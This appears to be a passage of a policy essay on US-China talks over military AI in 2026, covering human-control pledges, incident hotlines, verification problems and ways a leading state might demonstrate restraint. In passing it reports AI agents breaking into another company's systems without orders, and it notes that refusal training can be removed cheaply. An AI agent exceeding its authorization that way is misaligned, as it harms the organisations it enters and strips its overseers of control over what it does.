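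After Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using the administration's preferred name for the technology, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). The passages of this fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) set up ways to communicate but do not limit any weapon or program. That suited Trump, who had said before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)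 also reports a Chinese statement about a memorandum on military crisis communication, which the two sides had not yet signed.

Two months later, the details of the incident channel were still unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

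### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a third version from the same interview, in which neither side would launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

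These versions would forbid quite different things. Some ships have guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles, which is a military decision made without a human. The first version would ban such guns, but the other two probably would not. Under the third, a commander could order a major operation in person and then let drones choose every target. An officer who glances at a machine's list of targets for a few seconds before approving it also counts as "involved". On that reading, the United States could repeat everything its officials have described doing with AI in Iran.

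In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against the risks of AI and to ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua attributes these words to Xi alone and reports no agreement on military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American broadcaster Voice of America, reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not reply when The Epoch Times asked about it.

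It is unclear from these accounts whether the leaders discussed AI in nuclear weapons. Bessent listed nuclear weapons as a separate subject of the talks. An agreement on "major" operations would presumably cover a nuclear launch, but he did not say so.

Bessent was with Trump when the meeting began, and his account is close to what Xi says in public, so the leaders probably did say something of the kind. The evidence supports an oral understanding, but only the American side has described it, through its Treasury secretary rather than a defence official. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The 2024 statement is firmer than this understanding but covers much less.

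### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more detailed proposals. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reports that the dialogue helps inform official discussions, though neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

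Sisson wants only humans to be able to authorize an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants energy, finance and healthcare to be protected. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

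| Proposal | Step towards a first strike that it would block | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may start cyberattacks on nuclear command | An AI agent breaks in without orders, and the victim prepares for war | A human orders the break-in, or the victim mistakes spying for an attack |
| AI may not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons | A machine turns a false alarm into a launch | A leader believes the false alarm and orders the launch |
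| A shared definition of human control | One side finds that the other's "control" is looser than its own and assumes that it cheated | Neither side can see whether the other follows the definition |
| A hotline for AI incidents | The victim treats an accident as a deliberate attack | Nobody answers, or the victim does not believe the caller |

Sisson's rule addresses the kind of accident that happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders. But the rule has a gap. In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A rule on attacks will not cover this case if it exempts automatic defence.

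Two governments can sign the same commitment to human control and mean different things by it. One might consider 30 seconds to approve a strike sufficient, while the other insists on half an hour and access to the underlying evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

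A hotline works only if the other side believes the caller. In the earlier example, the Chinese minister finds American hackers in a nuclear network and puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. Washington then calls to say that the intrusion was an accident. An innocent government would certainly make that call, but suppose an attacker would also make it six times in ten, to buy time. The minister's estimate should then fall only to about 38 per cent, still well above the 20 per cent at which striking first looked better. To bring it below 20 per cent, the minister would have to think that fewer than one attacker in four would call. Washington could help by saying which computers its software had entered and how to remove it, since an attacker would be unlikely to reveal that.

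The two countries already have a military crisis hotline, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on it about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks this is a result of the Chinese system, in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. American officials might also have nothing useful to say if they took as long as OpenAI did to recognise their own agents' work. Jiang's hotline would at least allow a government to say that it was still investigating. It would help most in slow incidents, such as the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship, and least in the fast ones that worry the experts, in which leaders might have only minutes.

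### Why software is hard to inspect

American satellites could check Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty because interceptors and radars are large and stay in place. But an agreement on AI would mostly concern what software does. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a rival would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not do what the agreement forbids and that there are no others.

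A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the model's parameters can undo that training cheaply. An inspector who tested a model would also need proof that nobody had altered it afterwards. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large numbers of chips across the country. If a banned program runs in one of 200 data centres and inspectors can visit 20 at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one. Even then, the owner could delete the program or copy it elsewhere before they arrived.

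Inspecting for human control would be even more awkward. To confirm that a person has to approve a Chinese launch, American inspectors would want to see how warnings reach China's leaders and how orders reach the missile crews. The same information would help American hackers cut those links. The United States would have the same reason to keep Chinese inspectors out. Inspectors who examine a leading AI model might also learn how to build one, which gives its owner another reason to refuse.

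Talking about risks and reporting accidents require no inspections, which may be why the two governments went no further than these steps. Sisson's and Jiang's red lines would depend largely on trust, although a government also has its own reasons to keep its software from attacking a nuclear power by mistake.

### Could a leading state prove its restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They accept that this would be difficult and that such power may never exist. But a rival might still launch a preventive attack merely out of fear that it will.

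They identify two obstacles. The gains from dominating everyone else could be so large that no ordinary penalty would outweigh them. Intentions can also change, because power may change the people who hold it and new people may take over. This second obstacle applies to Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

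Even a gesture of goodwill that requires sacrifice is very weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Suppose an aggressive American government values dominating China at 100 and a restrained one values it at 0, and either would lose 10 in a Chinese preventive attack. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 to make a gesture that averted the attack. The aggressive one would sacrifice up to 110, because averting the attack would also give it the chance to dominate China. It can therefore copy any gesture that the restrained government would be willing to make.

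A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is better, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Damage to America's reputation probably would not be enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would care less what others thought of it.

One measure available now is for Congress to tighten its control over the use of force. A Chinese official would want to know whether that control was real. Presidents have often claimed the right to carry out limited strikes without a vote, as the Trump administration did over the 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites. One failed reform bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a first strike with autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

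Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But models do not always follow these documents, and governments can look for other models. Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products, so an American company's rules are unlikely to reassure a Chinese planner much.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that their stronger measures are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to make it keep its word, and a dominant United States might take them back. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

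Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons built so that they can fire only in response to an attack. If a rival could verify this, the weapons would belong in the safer half of Jervis's table, where defensive forces look different from offensive ones. But a nuclear missile defence that fires only at incoming missiles would meet this definition and could still support a disarming strike carried out with older weapons. Patell and Guest recognise that the shields would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, but missile defences would also have to work only when their owner had not started the war.

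Another mechanism would cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy that could forge the signal could switch them off during a war. Patell and Guest say China may already have a manual version of this mechanism through Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure. If so, a weakness that American agencies are trying to repair may partly reassure Beijing.

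None of these measures would satisfy a government that was sure the United States would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. Patell and Guest's best argument is that no government is likely to be so sure. Suppose Beijing would attack only if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States would use AI to threaten the Chinese state's survival. If Beijing were certain that Washington would gain the power to do so, lowering its estimate of American hostility from 80 to 60 per cent would make no difference. If it saw only a 30 per cent chance of Washington gaining that power, the same change would lower the overall risk from 24 to 18 per cent, which is below the threshold, and Beijing would not attack. China would also need reassurance only until it caught up.

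This makes modest measures worth trying, but it also means careless talk can do damage. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said the United States must stay ahead and called Chinese models dangerous. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command five days after the September summit. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgement in military AI. They would be harder to take back than a remark on television, but Congress has not passed them.

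### Who gains from limits

Trump has refused to put "brakes" on American AI and has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. NSC 68 raised a similar concern about an agreement on atomic weapons. The concern has some merit. A ban on AI-assisted targeting, for example, would weaken the United States more than China if American forces are better at it.

By the same logic, China should welcome limits, and in some cases it does. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. But China also insists that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it suspects that many American controls are meant to preserve American dominance.

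China has a stronger reason to resist limits on its nuclear forces. At the September summit Trump called for arms control talks that would include Russia, according to the fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Suppose China accepted a cap at its present 620 or so warheads, and that 10 per cent of them, or 62, would survive an American attack. If better tracking cut the survival rate to 5 per cent, only 31 would survive, and China would need 1,240 warheads to get back to 62, which the cap would forbid. The more China fears for its missiles, the less reason it has to accept a cap, unless the United States also limits its ability to find them.

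Each government therefore has reason to favour limits on what the other does well. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use restricts almost nothing either wants to do, which is probably why they could agree on it in 2024. A more ambitious bargain might trade Chinese limits on warheads for American limits on tracking and missile defence, much as the United States and the Soviet Union traded limits in 1972. Satellites can count silos and interceptors, but nobody has a way to count programs that search for missile launchers. China would be giving up weapons under limits the United States could check, without being able to check American promises about software.
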